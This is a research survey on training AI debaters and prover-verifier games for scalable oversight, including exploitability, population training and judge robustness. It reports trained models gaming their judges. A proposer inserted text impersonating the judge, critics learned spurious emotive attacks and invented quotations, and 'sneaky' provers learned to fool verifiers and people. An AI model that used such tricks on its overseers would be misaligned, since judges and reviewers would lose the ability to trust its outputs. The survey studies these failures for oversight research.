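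Each debate question is like a separate game, and a training run seldom repeats one. Suppose a proposer wins all eight debates on a question, and results on other questions predict a 70% win rate. The baseline for each debate combines the average score of the other seven, which is 1, with the predicted 0.7. Giving the prediction the weight of four debates (κ = 4) makes the baseline 0.89, so each win has an advantage of 0.11. A baseline from this question alone would make every advantage zero.

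### Best responses, frozen pools and payoff tables

Training a language model against a frozen opponent is ordinary reinforcement learning, so the search for a new best response carries over directly, but the response is often narrow. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The attacker trained against the fixed defender also kept the seed's intent in only about 60% of its prompts, so some of its success came from changing the task.

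A narrow best response is still useful in PSRO, since the next mixture can account for it. But each round may reveal only one of many weaknesses, so a developer may want to train several responses per round.

There is less evidence for frozen pools. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) trains a model to prefer annotated answers to its previous version's answers, and its previous version's answers to the initial model's. The two frozen copies provide answers for comparison but don't compete against the model in a judged contest.

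*GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker alongside a collection of different defenders, all of which keep learning. Later attacker checkpoints were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender checkpoint. If training were cycling, some later attackers should do worse against older defenders, so this run shows little sign of cycling. But the comparison covers only defenders from that run, so it can't measure exploitability.

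*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a method much closer to PSRO. In its Red Teaming Game, populations of attackers and defenders converse over several turns. A solver finds mixtures over the existing policies, and training is used to search for stronger policies to add. A diversity measure discourages attackers from repeating the same approach.

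Ma and colleagues report that their game has the spinning-top shape described earlier and take this as confirmation that the game needs a population. The shape alone doesn't establish that, because in Czarnecki and colleagues' account a small population can be enough for a learner that starts near the narrow top, and a capable language model might start there.

A limited search for work published since September 2025 found no language-model debaters trained with leagues, checkpoint pools or PSRO. The closest recent PSRO example was Hennes and colleagues' work, in which a language model writes policies as programs while its weights stay fixed.

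#### Drawing opponents without distorting the mixture

A random number generator should draw the opponent before each debate, since Foster found that language models make such draws badly.

When a training method compares debates on the same question, as the self-play update does, and the group includes different opponents, some of the differences in reward reflect which opponent was drawn and not the learner's skill. For example, if the learner wins 90% of debates against opponent A and 30% against B, and the mixture uses each half the time, the mean squared advantage is 0.24 with a shared baseline and 0.15 when each opponent has its own. Using one opponent for the whole group and changing it between questions also gives the lower figure.

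But GRPO, a common method of this kind, also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. That standard deviation is 0.30 against A and 0.46 against B, so debates against A get about one and a half times as much weight as debates against B. The learner trains as if the mixture were 60% A and 40% B, which favors the opponent it already beats. Dividing every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this.

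#### Filling and solving the table

A payoff table works for language models as it does for other agents, provided that the same judge and rules apply to every pairing. More debates reduce sampling error but don't correct a judge's bias, so the mixture computed from the table may still favour misleading debaters.

An ordinary linear-programming solver should calculate the mixture. Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B unfamiliar zero-sum payoff tables and counted a success if the best of four attempts was close to equilibrium. The model succeeded on 34% of tables with two actions per player, but on only 2% of those with five. Training on solved examples with two or three actions raised its success rate on the five-action tables to 61%, compared with 100% for the solver.

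### Resets to a starting model

None of the language-model games above includes a test of AlphaStar's exploiter resets, so their value for language models is unknown. They look easy to transfer, because an exploiter could be reset to the model from before debate training, which can already argue.

The choice of starting model could matter a lot. Paulus and colleagues couldn't use the standard Llama 3.1 8B as an attacker because its safety training made it refuse the role, so they used a version with its refusals removed. A debate exploiter might have a milder form of this problem if its starting model avoids one-sided or misleading arguments. It could miss weaknesses that a less restrained opponent would find.

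After a reset, exploiters may also struggle to catch up with a strong debater, as they did in TStarBot-X, so some could start from the current debater instead.

### Adapters and prompts as population members

A population of full language models takes a lot of storage. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the kind of adapter La Malfa and colleagues used, all members share one frozen base model. For a weight matrix *W*, member *i* uses

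$$W_i=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}B_iA_i$$

If *W* is a *d* × *d* matrix, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*. The rank *r* is small, and α controls the adapter's influence. With *d* = 5,000 and *r* = 32, an adapter needs 320,000 numbers for this matrix, while a full copy needs 25 million.

La Malfa and colleagues' largest adapter for the 14B model has about 250 million weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 0.5 GB, while the full model takes up 28 GB. A population of fifty would need about 53 GB, including the shared base model, while fifty full copies would need 1.4 TB. Saving a checkpoint means saving its adapter, and resetting a member means starting a new adapter.

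Prompts take up even less space. A developer could create Evidence, Overload and Rebuttal debaters by giving one model three sets of instructions. However, these debaters stay frozen only if the model's weights do. If the developer keeps training the model, all three debaters change and their entries in the payoff table become outdated. Prompts also elicit only what the model can already do, so they may miss a style the model would have to learn through training.

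Adapters can learn such a style, but they limit how far each member can move from the base model. The mixed results at 14B suggest that full training may sometimes find better policies. Some of La Malfa and colleagues' adapters also collapsed and produced nonsense, such as a long row of exclamation marks, and larger models needed careful tuning to avoid this.

Members built on the same base may also share its blind spots. Attacks from the separate adapters were longer and more varied in wording than Self-RedTeam's, but an analysis of their meaning placed them in much the same region. A debate population could contain many versions of one argument and no opponent that exposes its flaw. Adapters are therefore better for building a population than for certifying it. The final exploitability test should include a fully trained attacker and, if possible, one built on a different base model.

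### Which parts carry over

| Part | Verdict | Evidence and necessary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh best response | Carries over | Reinforcement learning works against a frozen model, but Liu and colleagues' attacker relied mostly on one tactic. Train several responses. |
| Frozen pool | Largely untested | *Triplets Better Than Pairs* uses past copies for comparison, and *GPT-Red* uses checkpoints for evaluation. Neither tests a pool of frozen debate opponents. |
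| Mixture drawn per game | Needs changing | Draw the opponent outside the model, and keep group normalisation from altering the mixture. |
| Payoff table | Carries over in principle | Ma and colleagues use population-based solving for red teaming. Debaters need a consistent judge and an ordinary solver. |
| Resets to a starting model | Untested | No result above isolates resets. The starting model must be willing and able to attack. |
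| Shared weights for both roles | Carries over with changes | Self-RedTeam works with separate normalisation for each role. Separate adapters helped most at 3B and gave no consistent advantage at larger sizes. |

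## Experiments that trained or optimised debaters

Published experiments on language-model debaters use simpler methods than PSRO or league training. An October 2026 review of the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists three projects that trained debaters, all using some form of self-play. Another project selected the strongest of many sampled arguments without changing the models' weights.

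### Preference training on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama-3-8B to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. They knew of only one earlier attempt, in which Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained Claude on single-turn debates in 2023, but the judge did not become significantly more accurate.

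The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages of it that they quoted. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. They wrote their openings at the same time, then replied to each other. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, gave a probability for each answer.

Llama first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. This gave the supervised model from which all later training started. The team then collected pairs of speeches as follows:

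1. The current model debates a copy of itself, and one side is the target.
2. The target writes two openings instead of one. The opponent's single opening is used with both.
3. After each opening, the target writes two replies, which makes four complete debates.
4. The judge scores all four. A reply's score is the judge's confidence in the target's answer at the end of that debate. An opening's score is the average over the two debates that contain it.

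Each such debate yielded one pair of openings and two pairs of replies. With two debates on each of 1,252 questions, a round produced 7,512 pairs.

The model learned from these pairs by a variant of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the better text in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. Ordinary DPO records only which text won. Arnesen and colleagues also used the margin. If the judge's confidence was *C*₀ after one speech and *C*₁ after the other, the model was trained to match

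$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_0-g_1)\big)\;\text{ to }\;\sigma\big(7\,(C_0-C_1)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and *g*₀ and *g*₁ are the log-probabilities of the two speeches under the model in training, minus their log-probabilities under a fixed reference model. β acts as a KL penalty. If the judge's confidence is 70% after one speech and 50% after the other, the target is an 80% preference for the first. If the confidences are 51% and 50%, the target is 52%.

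After two rounds of training, the final model had a 67% win rate against an average checkpoint, compared with 31% for the supervised model, based on Elo ratings from a round-robin. The final model won 82.5% of its debates against the supervised model. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the final model debated itself than when the supervised model did, although the reward never depended on which answer was correct.

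Training in consultancy, by contrast, did not make the judge more accurate, although it raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with the lone consultant from 36% to about half.

Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of single consultancies. This gain probably didn't come from refutation, which is central to the case for debate. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants arguing for opposite answers, neither of whom had seen the other's case. Its verdicts were also as accurate in debates without replies as in debates with them.

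The debaters learned to quote more, and the final model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the supervised model's. Its arguments also worked on a judge it hadn't trained against. The debaters' win rates under the fine-tuned judge and an ordinary GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. But quotation is especially useful to a judge who can't read the story, so we can learn less from the experiment about tasks where the judge sees all the evidence but has trouble understanding it.

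### Old debates are not old opponents

Before the second round, Arnesen and colleagues had the first-round model debate itself and added the new pairs to the old ones. They then went back to the supervised model and trained it on all 15,024 pairs.

Half of the final model's training pairs came from debates against the supervised model and half from debates against the first-round model. This resembles fictitious play, which would also train a third policy against an equal mixture of its two predecessors.

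However, the speeches on both sides of the old debates are already fixed. In fictitious play, the new policy would debate the old opponents itself and could discover arguments that beat them. Here, it could only learn which of its predecessors' speeches had done better. If the supervised model sometimes used Evidence or Overload but never Rebuttal, none of its 7,512 pairs could show that Rebuttal beats Overload. The scores of openings have a similar problem, because they depend on how well the old model followed them up.

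The KL penalty also kept the final model from being a full best response, and there were only two rounds. The team evaluated individual checkpoints, whereas Robinson's theorem covers the average of all policies.

### Critics that learned spurious attacks

In a 2026 project on competition mathematics, the proposer could choose its own answer. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The short protocol, propose–critique–decide, was proposer–critic debate with a single critique. In the long version, the proposer answered the critique and the critic spoke last.

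Training used plain self-play with shared weights. Each update used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and subtracted the average reward separately for each role. For comparison, the team trained one proposer on the judge's verdict without a critic and another on the correct answers.

Proposer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate versions ended with accuracy between that of the two comparison runs, as the team had expected. When another copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge, the runs barely differed. That judge had been almost perfect at the start, so a critic could do little to improve it.

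The critic learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In the long version, it often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then called it incorrect in its last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 updates with the Llama judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The stronger judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly and by less.

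The proposer could keep improving while the judge got worse because self-play subtracts the average reward, so the proposer learns from the difference between how often the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of solutions are correct. At first the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, so 87% of its verdicts are right. Later it accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, so only 36.5% of its verdicts are right. The difference in acceptance rates has fallen from 50 to 25 percentage points, which weakens the training signal, but the signal still favours correct solutions. It would disappear if the judge accepted correct and wrong solutions equally often, for instance because the critic won every debate.

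The spurious critiques are a result of self-play, but they don't show that self-play failed to approach equilibrium. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution and no penalty for being wrong. If emphatic language can sway this judge, a critic at equilibrium may use it. Training against older proposers or a larger population wouldn't remove that incentive. The team suggested changing the game instead, by penalising critiques that the proposer can expose as spurious or by having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. It had not yet tested either change.

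The accuracy result is preliminary. It comes from one random seed, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the run without a critic. The team also ran no control with a static critic, which would have shown whether training the critic contributed anything. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen had largely mastered these problems before training. They suspect this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it some room to improve.

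### More training, with a limit on critiques

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a similar experiment with more capable models and harder problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model by self-play, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge.

Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such text, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

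With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as informative for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell which checkpoint is best.

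The statistical analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, so it overstates how certain the higher peak is. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on the proposer's solutions. This slower training could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but it is unlikely to explain why the debaters' behaviour looked so different.

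In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed, as expected from the example above once correct solutions stop winning more often than wrong ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse.

Even with a limit, the critic didn't become honest. It found real gaps in solutions, but it also complained about ambiguous wording in problems and rarely conceded late in training. When the team weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic made up quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Giving the proposer a rebuttal made both the weak judge and the proposer more accurate. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had shown no advantage.

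Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that bluffs, because the user will see only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible. They worry that a word limit strict enough to prevent bluffing may also cut out the explanation of a subtle error.

A model judge may have different weaknesses from a human judge. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained to debate, argue over scientific and technological claims before several kinds of judge. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall, from 85.3% to 79.0%. None of the training experiments used human verdicts as the reward, so it is unclear which tricks a critic would learn to use on human judges.

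### Optimising both sides without training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to test whether the critic needs to be optimised at all. Sampling lets researchers vary the optimisation pressure on each player separately, which is difficult when both are learning.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 without private reasoning. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and the probability it assigned to "yes" was the proposer's score. The 28 questions covered programming, formal proofs in the language Lean and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The team chose questions that Sonnet solved in at most 60% of attempts.

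For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each.
2. Have the judge score every combination of solution and critique.
3. For each solution, calculate the average score it would get if the critic drew *m* critiques and used the most damaging one.
4. Treat that average as the solution's value. Calculate how often the proposer would choose each solution if it drew *n* solutions and kept the one with the highest value.
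5. Add up the probabilities of the correct solutions. This is the proposer's accuracy.

The procedure is nested because the critic's choice comes first and determines what the proposer's choice is worth. The probabilities in steps 3 and 4 need no new samples. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom among *N*, the proposer chooses it with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

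With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the best solution is chosen 18% of the time instead of 2%. Setting *m* = 1 gives a *static critic*, which is prompted but not optimised. Adding 20 rebuttals to each critique brings the total to about 52,500 model calls per question.

An invented example shows what optimising the critic can change. Suppose there is one wrong solution and one correct one, and one in ten critiques of the wrong solution contains a working counterexample.

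| Solution | Score after most critiques | Score after the rare critique | Value with static critic | Value with best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| correct | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The proposer prefers the wrong solution when it faces the static critic. A critic that chooses the best of ten critiques finds the counterexample 65% of the time, and the proposer then prefers the correct solution. If the labels are swapped, so that the rare critique is a bluff that makes the judge reject a correct solution, optimising the critic moves the proposer from the correct solution to the wrong one.

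In the real experiment, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the programming questions, even as the judge's approval rose, but raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 points. A static critic generally improved on the judge alone. Adding a rebuttal hurt on Lean proofs but helped with programming and puzzles, where the gains were larger than those from giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

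Optimising the critic did not measurably change average accuracy in any of the three domains. The result was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time.

This average combines questions with different results. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critic helped because it computed a counterexample more often. On another question, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

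### Whether the critic has to learn

In proposer–critic debate, a proposer that trains for long enough against a frozen critic may learn which errors the critic misses. If a frozen critic were always enough, two-sided training would be unnecessary. A developer could write a good critic prompt, freeze the critic and train the proposer by ordinary reinforcement learning. With only the proposer learning, the two players couldn't cycle through counter-strategies, the critic couldn't learn spurious attacks, and there would be little reason to maintain a population of critics.

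Arcadia Alignment calls its own result inconclusive, for several reasons.

The questions may have been too easy for a better critic to help much, since the proposer already came close to the highest possible accuracy in two of the three domains with a critic and a rebuttal. The proposer may also have been optimised too weakly. Best-of-ten selection is much weaker than training, and accuracy against the static critic had mostly not begun to fall. An optimised critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to fool a static one.

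Best-of-N sampling also treats every question separately. With reinforcement learning, a proposer can learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others, like the impersonation in Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic. Another of their experiments suggests that such tricks generalise easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them. A static critic that handles 50 independently sampled solutions might therefore fail against a proposer that has used one trick thousands of times in training.

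The estimates also become noisier as *m* grows, because they depend on fewer critiques, yet any benefit would be largest when *m* is high. On programming questions with a rebuttal, optimising the critic seemed to help slightly, but the effect was within the margin of error.

The static critic in this study was also better than its name suggests. Its prompt told it to attack every solution and never concede, which is how self-play taught the critics in the training experiments to behave. Each solution's value was also averaged over 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that averaging many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging one had little effect except on programming questions with a rebuttal. A static critic would give a much noisier signal in a training run, where each solution may get only one critique.

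Limited evidence from training, however, suggests that critics should be trained alongside the models they criticise. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, proposers trained against frozen critics did no better than those trained without a critic, and some did worse. The team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, but gave no figures for these runs. *RLAC* (Wu, 2026) also reports that a critic trained together with a text generator works better than a fixed one. But that method includes a verification step, which should make bluffing less effective than it is with a judge who can be persuaded.

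The strength of the critic relative to the judge may explain some of the disagreement. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested untrained critics with five pairs of debaters and judges on programming tasks and visual puzzles. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, the judge checked less after the critic had spoken, and debate had no effect.

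Kenton and colleagues' model was at first slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems. A frozen critic of similar ability might have failed the same test, but training could let a critic overtake the judge. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, though Elasky and colleagues' comparison is easy to run before deciding whether to train the critic.

A critic that recognises an error still has to convince the judge, which limits what training can achieve. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and gave the critic a reward based on correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

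The missing experiment would compare full training runs with no critic, a static critic and a trained critic, giving the proposer the same number of updates in each. It would need several random seeds, and problems hard enough that the static critic eventually fails.

### Opponents and tests of exploitability

None of the four projects measured exploitability. The table shows what each used as an opponent and which results come closest to measuring it.

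| Project | Opponent during optimisation | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | current model, with pairs from the earlier round reused | round-robin among checkpoints |
| Propose–critique–decide | current model in the other role | judge's errors over training |
| Kenton and colleagues | current model in the other role | win rates against slightly older and newer checkpoints |
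| Arcadia Alignment | static critic or best of several critiques | win rates at each level of optimisation |

Arnesen and colleagues' final model had a 67% win rate against related models. The KataGo results showed that a player can beat related models and still lose to an attacker trained specifically against it.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by playing each checkpoint against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and later. The proposer improved against fixed critics until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against fixed proposers for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and there was no clear cycling. In a strong cycle, each new version should keep gaining on its recent opponents, so the plateau is some evidence against one. The debaters may still have been easy to exploit, because a fresh attacker might have found improvements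 that they missed, as the attackers in the Go experiments did for several rounds.

Arcadia Alignment's scores would give a rough lower bound on the exploitability of its untrained debaters. For example, if the best-of-ten proposer won 70% of debates against the static critic, and the static proposer won 40% against the best-of-ten critic, exploitability would be at least 15 percentage points.

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a frozen proposer, and that experiment has most of the parts needed for this measurement in trained debaters. The frozen proposer would have to be the final checkpoint from debate training, and the new critic would have to be rewarded for winning rather than for leading the judge to the truth. A new proposer would also have to be trained against the final critic.

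## Training provers against verifiers and estimators

In the debate experiments so far, the judge was frozen while the debaters learned. A related family of games trains the checker too. A *prover* argues for a claim, and a *verifier* or *estimator* learns to tell whether the claim is right. Most of these games have no opposing debater, so the checker has to avoid being misled by the prover without help.

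Provers and verifiers often have partly shared incentives. A verifier is rewarded for reaching the correct verdict and a prover for being believed, so both benefit when the verifier accepts a true claim. The verifier usually learns from known correct answers, whereas debate is meant to work without them. Because the players have different roles, it matters who commits to a strategy first and how fast each one learns.

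### A slow leader and a fast follower

In a Stackelberg game, the *leader* commits to a strategy, and the *follower* sees it and picks a best response. At a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader has chosen the strategy that gives it the best result once the follower has responded. Training can approximate this by updating the follower much faster than the leader, so the follower stays close to its best response.

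The three debating styles show why this can stop the cycling. Suppose the leader starts with pure Evidence and the follower learns Overload, which wins by 10 points. Rebuttal does best against Overload, so the leader shifts a tenth of its probability to Rebuttal, which cuts the follower's best gain to 6 points. When Rebuttal's share reaches one sixth, the gain falls to 3.3 points, and Evidence is as good a response as Overload. If the leader goes further, the follower switches to Evidence and the leader starts adding Overload. The leader is in effect minimising its own exploitability. With exact best responses and steps that shrink at a suitable rate, it reaches the equilibrium mixture.

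The follower has no such guarantee. Once the leader plays the equilibrium mixture, all three styles are best responses, so the follower may end up with pure Overload, which is exploitable by 30 points. A developer therefore has to decide which player needs to be robust.

In a zero-sum game where both players can mix their policies freely, either player can lead and still guarantee itself the game value. Who leads matters more when the players share some interests, or when the follower's strategy works only against one particular leader, and both cases occur below.

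### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game about yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the question and sends one message, always arguing for "yes", and the verifier tries to give the correct answer. A good outcome has *completeness*, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and *soundness*, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

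They worked out which orders of play lead to this outcome, assuming that a complete and sound verifier exists.

| Order of play | Is an equilibrium complete and sound? | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question | always | none |
| both commit at once, before seeing the question | sometimes | the verifier ignores the prover |
| prover commits before the verifier | not necessarily | the prover gives nothing away |
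| verifier commits after seeing the question | not necessarily | the verifier picks a rule that just outputs the right answer |

The failure with a leading prover comes from its loss function, the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half the claims are true. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If half of the messages make the verifier 90% sure of "yes" and the other half make it 10% sure, the average loss is 1.20. A prover that knows the verifier will adapt to it therefore does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier instead commits first to accepting only valid proofs, the prover does best by supplying a proof whenever one exists.

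In their experiments, Anil and colleagues used ordinary alternating updates, because calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier often takes too much computation. In one toy task, they updated the verifier five times for every prover update. This made the verifier the faster learner, although it is the leader in the theory. The method still worked on this task, for which they had proved that gradient descent on both players converges.

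They then froze the verifier and tried to fool it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. This is the exploitability test described earlier, applied to one side. In a second task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could see only part of the image, so it depended on the prover for the location. The verifier scored 0.99 to 1 in both tasks, where 1 means it was never fooled. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 because they had learned to trust messages without checking them.

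### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, moved the game to grade-school mathematics and language models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted solutions that people can check easily, a property they call *legibility*. A prover trained only to get correct answers became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

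Their prover has two roles, set by the prompt. The *helpful* prover gains reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, the *sneaky* prover for solutions that are wrong and convince it. Each round goes as follows:

1. Reset the verifier to its starting weights. Train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all previous rounds.
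2. Freeze the verifier and reset the prover to its starting weights.
3. Train the prover with PPO in both roles, on problems that the verifier didn't train on.
4. Stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. Save the prover and start the next round.

In step 1, every previous round supplies the same number of solutions, and each prover's contribution is half correct and half incorrect. The total number of solutions stays constant, so only the mixture changes from round to round.

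#### Results for verifiers and people

Kirchner and colleagues tested each verifier by training new provers solely to fool it, under three rewards, and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. From the second round of training onward, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round. The verifiers became more robust, but only to these attacks, as did the defences in the Go experiments.

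The size of the verifier also affected training. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

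To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems. But it solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

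Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, which suggests that those that fool a small model can also fool a person in a hurry. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

*Chain-of-thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In this experiment, the prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and convince the verifier, which may have caused part of the tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two jobs. A fixed solver finds the answer, and a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. Training was stable, and legibility improved without a loss of accuracy, but the evidence for the improvement is qualitative and doesn't include a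 large human study. Another possible cause of the tax, according to the paper, is that the original provers had no room to reason before writing their proofs.

#### When the verifier learns to recognise the prover

If sneaky solutions have a recognisable style, a verifier can score well in training by detecting that style, without learning to check the solutions. In the first round, a very small classifier could tell helpful and sneaky solutions apart almost perfectly. By the last round it did little better than chance, so the verifier could no longer rely on this shortcut.

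The result depended on the prover's reward. The reward that worked best gave a fixed penalty to any solution with a below-average verifier score, even if the solution was correct and the prover was in its helpful role. In both roles, the prover therefore had to make its solutions convincing first. Another reward gave priority to making the solution correct or incorrect, as the role required, over making it convincing. Under that reward, the styles of the two roles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

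### How close this comes to fictitious play

The verifier's half of each round is close to fictitious play, because it trains a new policy against a mixture of all past opponents, and supervised learning on labelled solutions should get reasonably close to a best response.

Stored data also work better in Kirchner and colleagues' game than in Arnesen and colleagues' second round of debate training, where the opponents' recorded speeches couldn't react to new arguments. In Kirchner's game, the prover finishes its solution before the verifier does anything, so a saved solution is what the old prover would have written for any verifier, and the old prover doesn't need to be run again.

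Unlike the verifier, the prover trains only against its newest opponent, whereas fictitious play would also include older verifiers. A sneaky prover could therefore return to a trick that an earlier verifier caught if the newest one no longer detects it. Keeping old solutions in the verifier's training data makes this less likely.

The scheme as a whole looks more like leader–follower training. In each round the prover trains until it has largely beaten the current verifier, as a follower should. The verifier changes gradually, as a leader should, because each new prover supplies only part of its data. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-leading equilibrium corresponds to completeness and soundness if provers can be any function from problems to solutions, but they have no guarantee that training neural networks finds such an equilibrium. Robinson's theorem doesn't provide that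 guarantee, because the game isn't zero-sum and each prover trains against the latest verifier, not an average of past ones.

### Theory and practice in neural interactive proofs

In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier can't ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the prover and verifier exchange several messages and proved a similar result. The two form a valid proof system exactly when they are at an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The theorem's losses measure performance on the worst question, not the average one, which makes the equilibrium harder to train for.

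They describe how a leader should update if it takes the follower's reaction into account. Let *L*ᵥ and *L*ₚ be the losses of verifier and prover. The prover takes ordinary gradient steps at a fast rate, and the verifier slowly follows

$$\theta_v \leftarrow \theta_v-\alpha_v\left[\nabla_v L_v-(\nabla_{vp}L_p)\,(\nabla_p^2L_p)^{-1}\,\nabla_pL_v\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the usual gradient with the prover held fixed. The second estimates how the prover's best response will shift when the verifier changes, and how much that shift will help or hurt the verifier. In a zero-sum game, the second term vanishes once the prover is at its best response, because no small change in the prover then affects either loss, so training the two at different speeds is enough. In prover–verifier games the term can matter, but computing it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for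 every weight of the prover, which is infeasible for a language model. The LOLA method replaces the inverse with a step size, but it may fail to converge.

Hammond and Adam-Day used neither method in their experiments, which they name as a limitation. They trained both sides independently with PPO on a toy problem, deciding whether two small graphs have the same structure. For a harder problem, checking whether a Python program meets its specification, they fine-tuned GPT-4o as prover and GPT-4o-mini as verifier by *expert iteration*, in which the models play and are then trained to imitate the successful attempts. In each of eight rounds, both models started afresh and trained on attempts from all previous rounds, as Kirchner and colleagues' verifier did.

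The procedure resembles the averaging half of fictitious self-play, without the best responses, because it imitates past successes rather than responding to past opponents.

On the graph problem, the verifier became almost perfect with one prover and several messages, but the other protocols, including debate, did not help. This is weak evidence about debate, because the problem has a simple solution in which the verifier asks about a random node. On the programs, every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. Protocols with several messages and one prover, or two cooperating provers, did best, with gains of around 11%.

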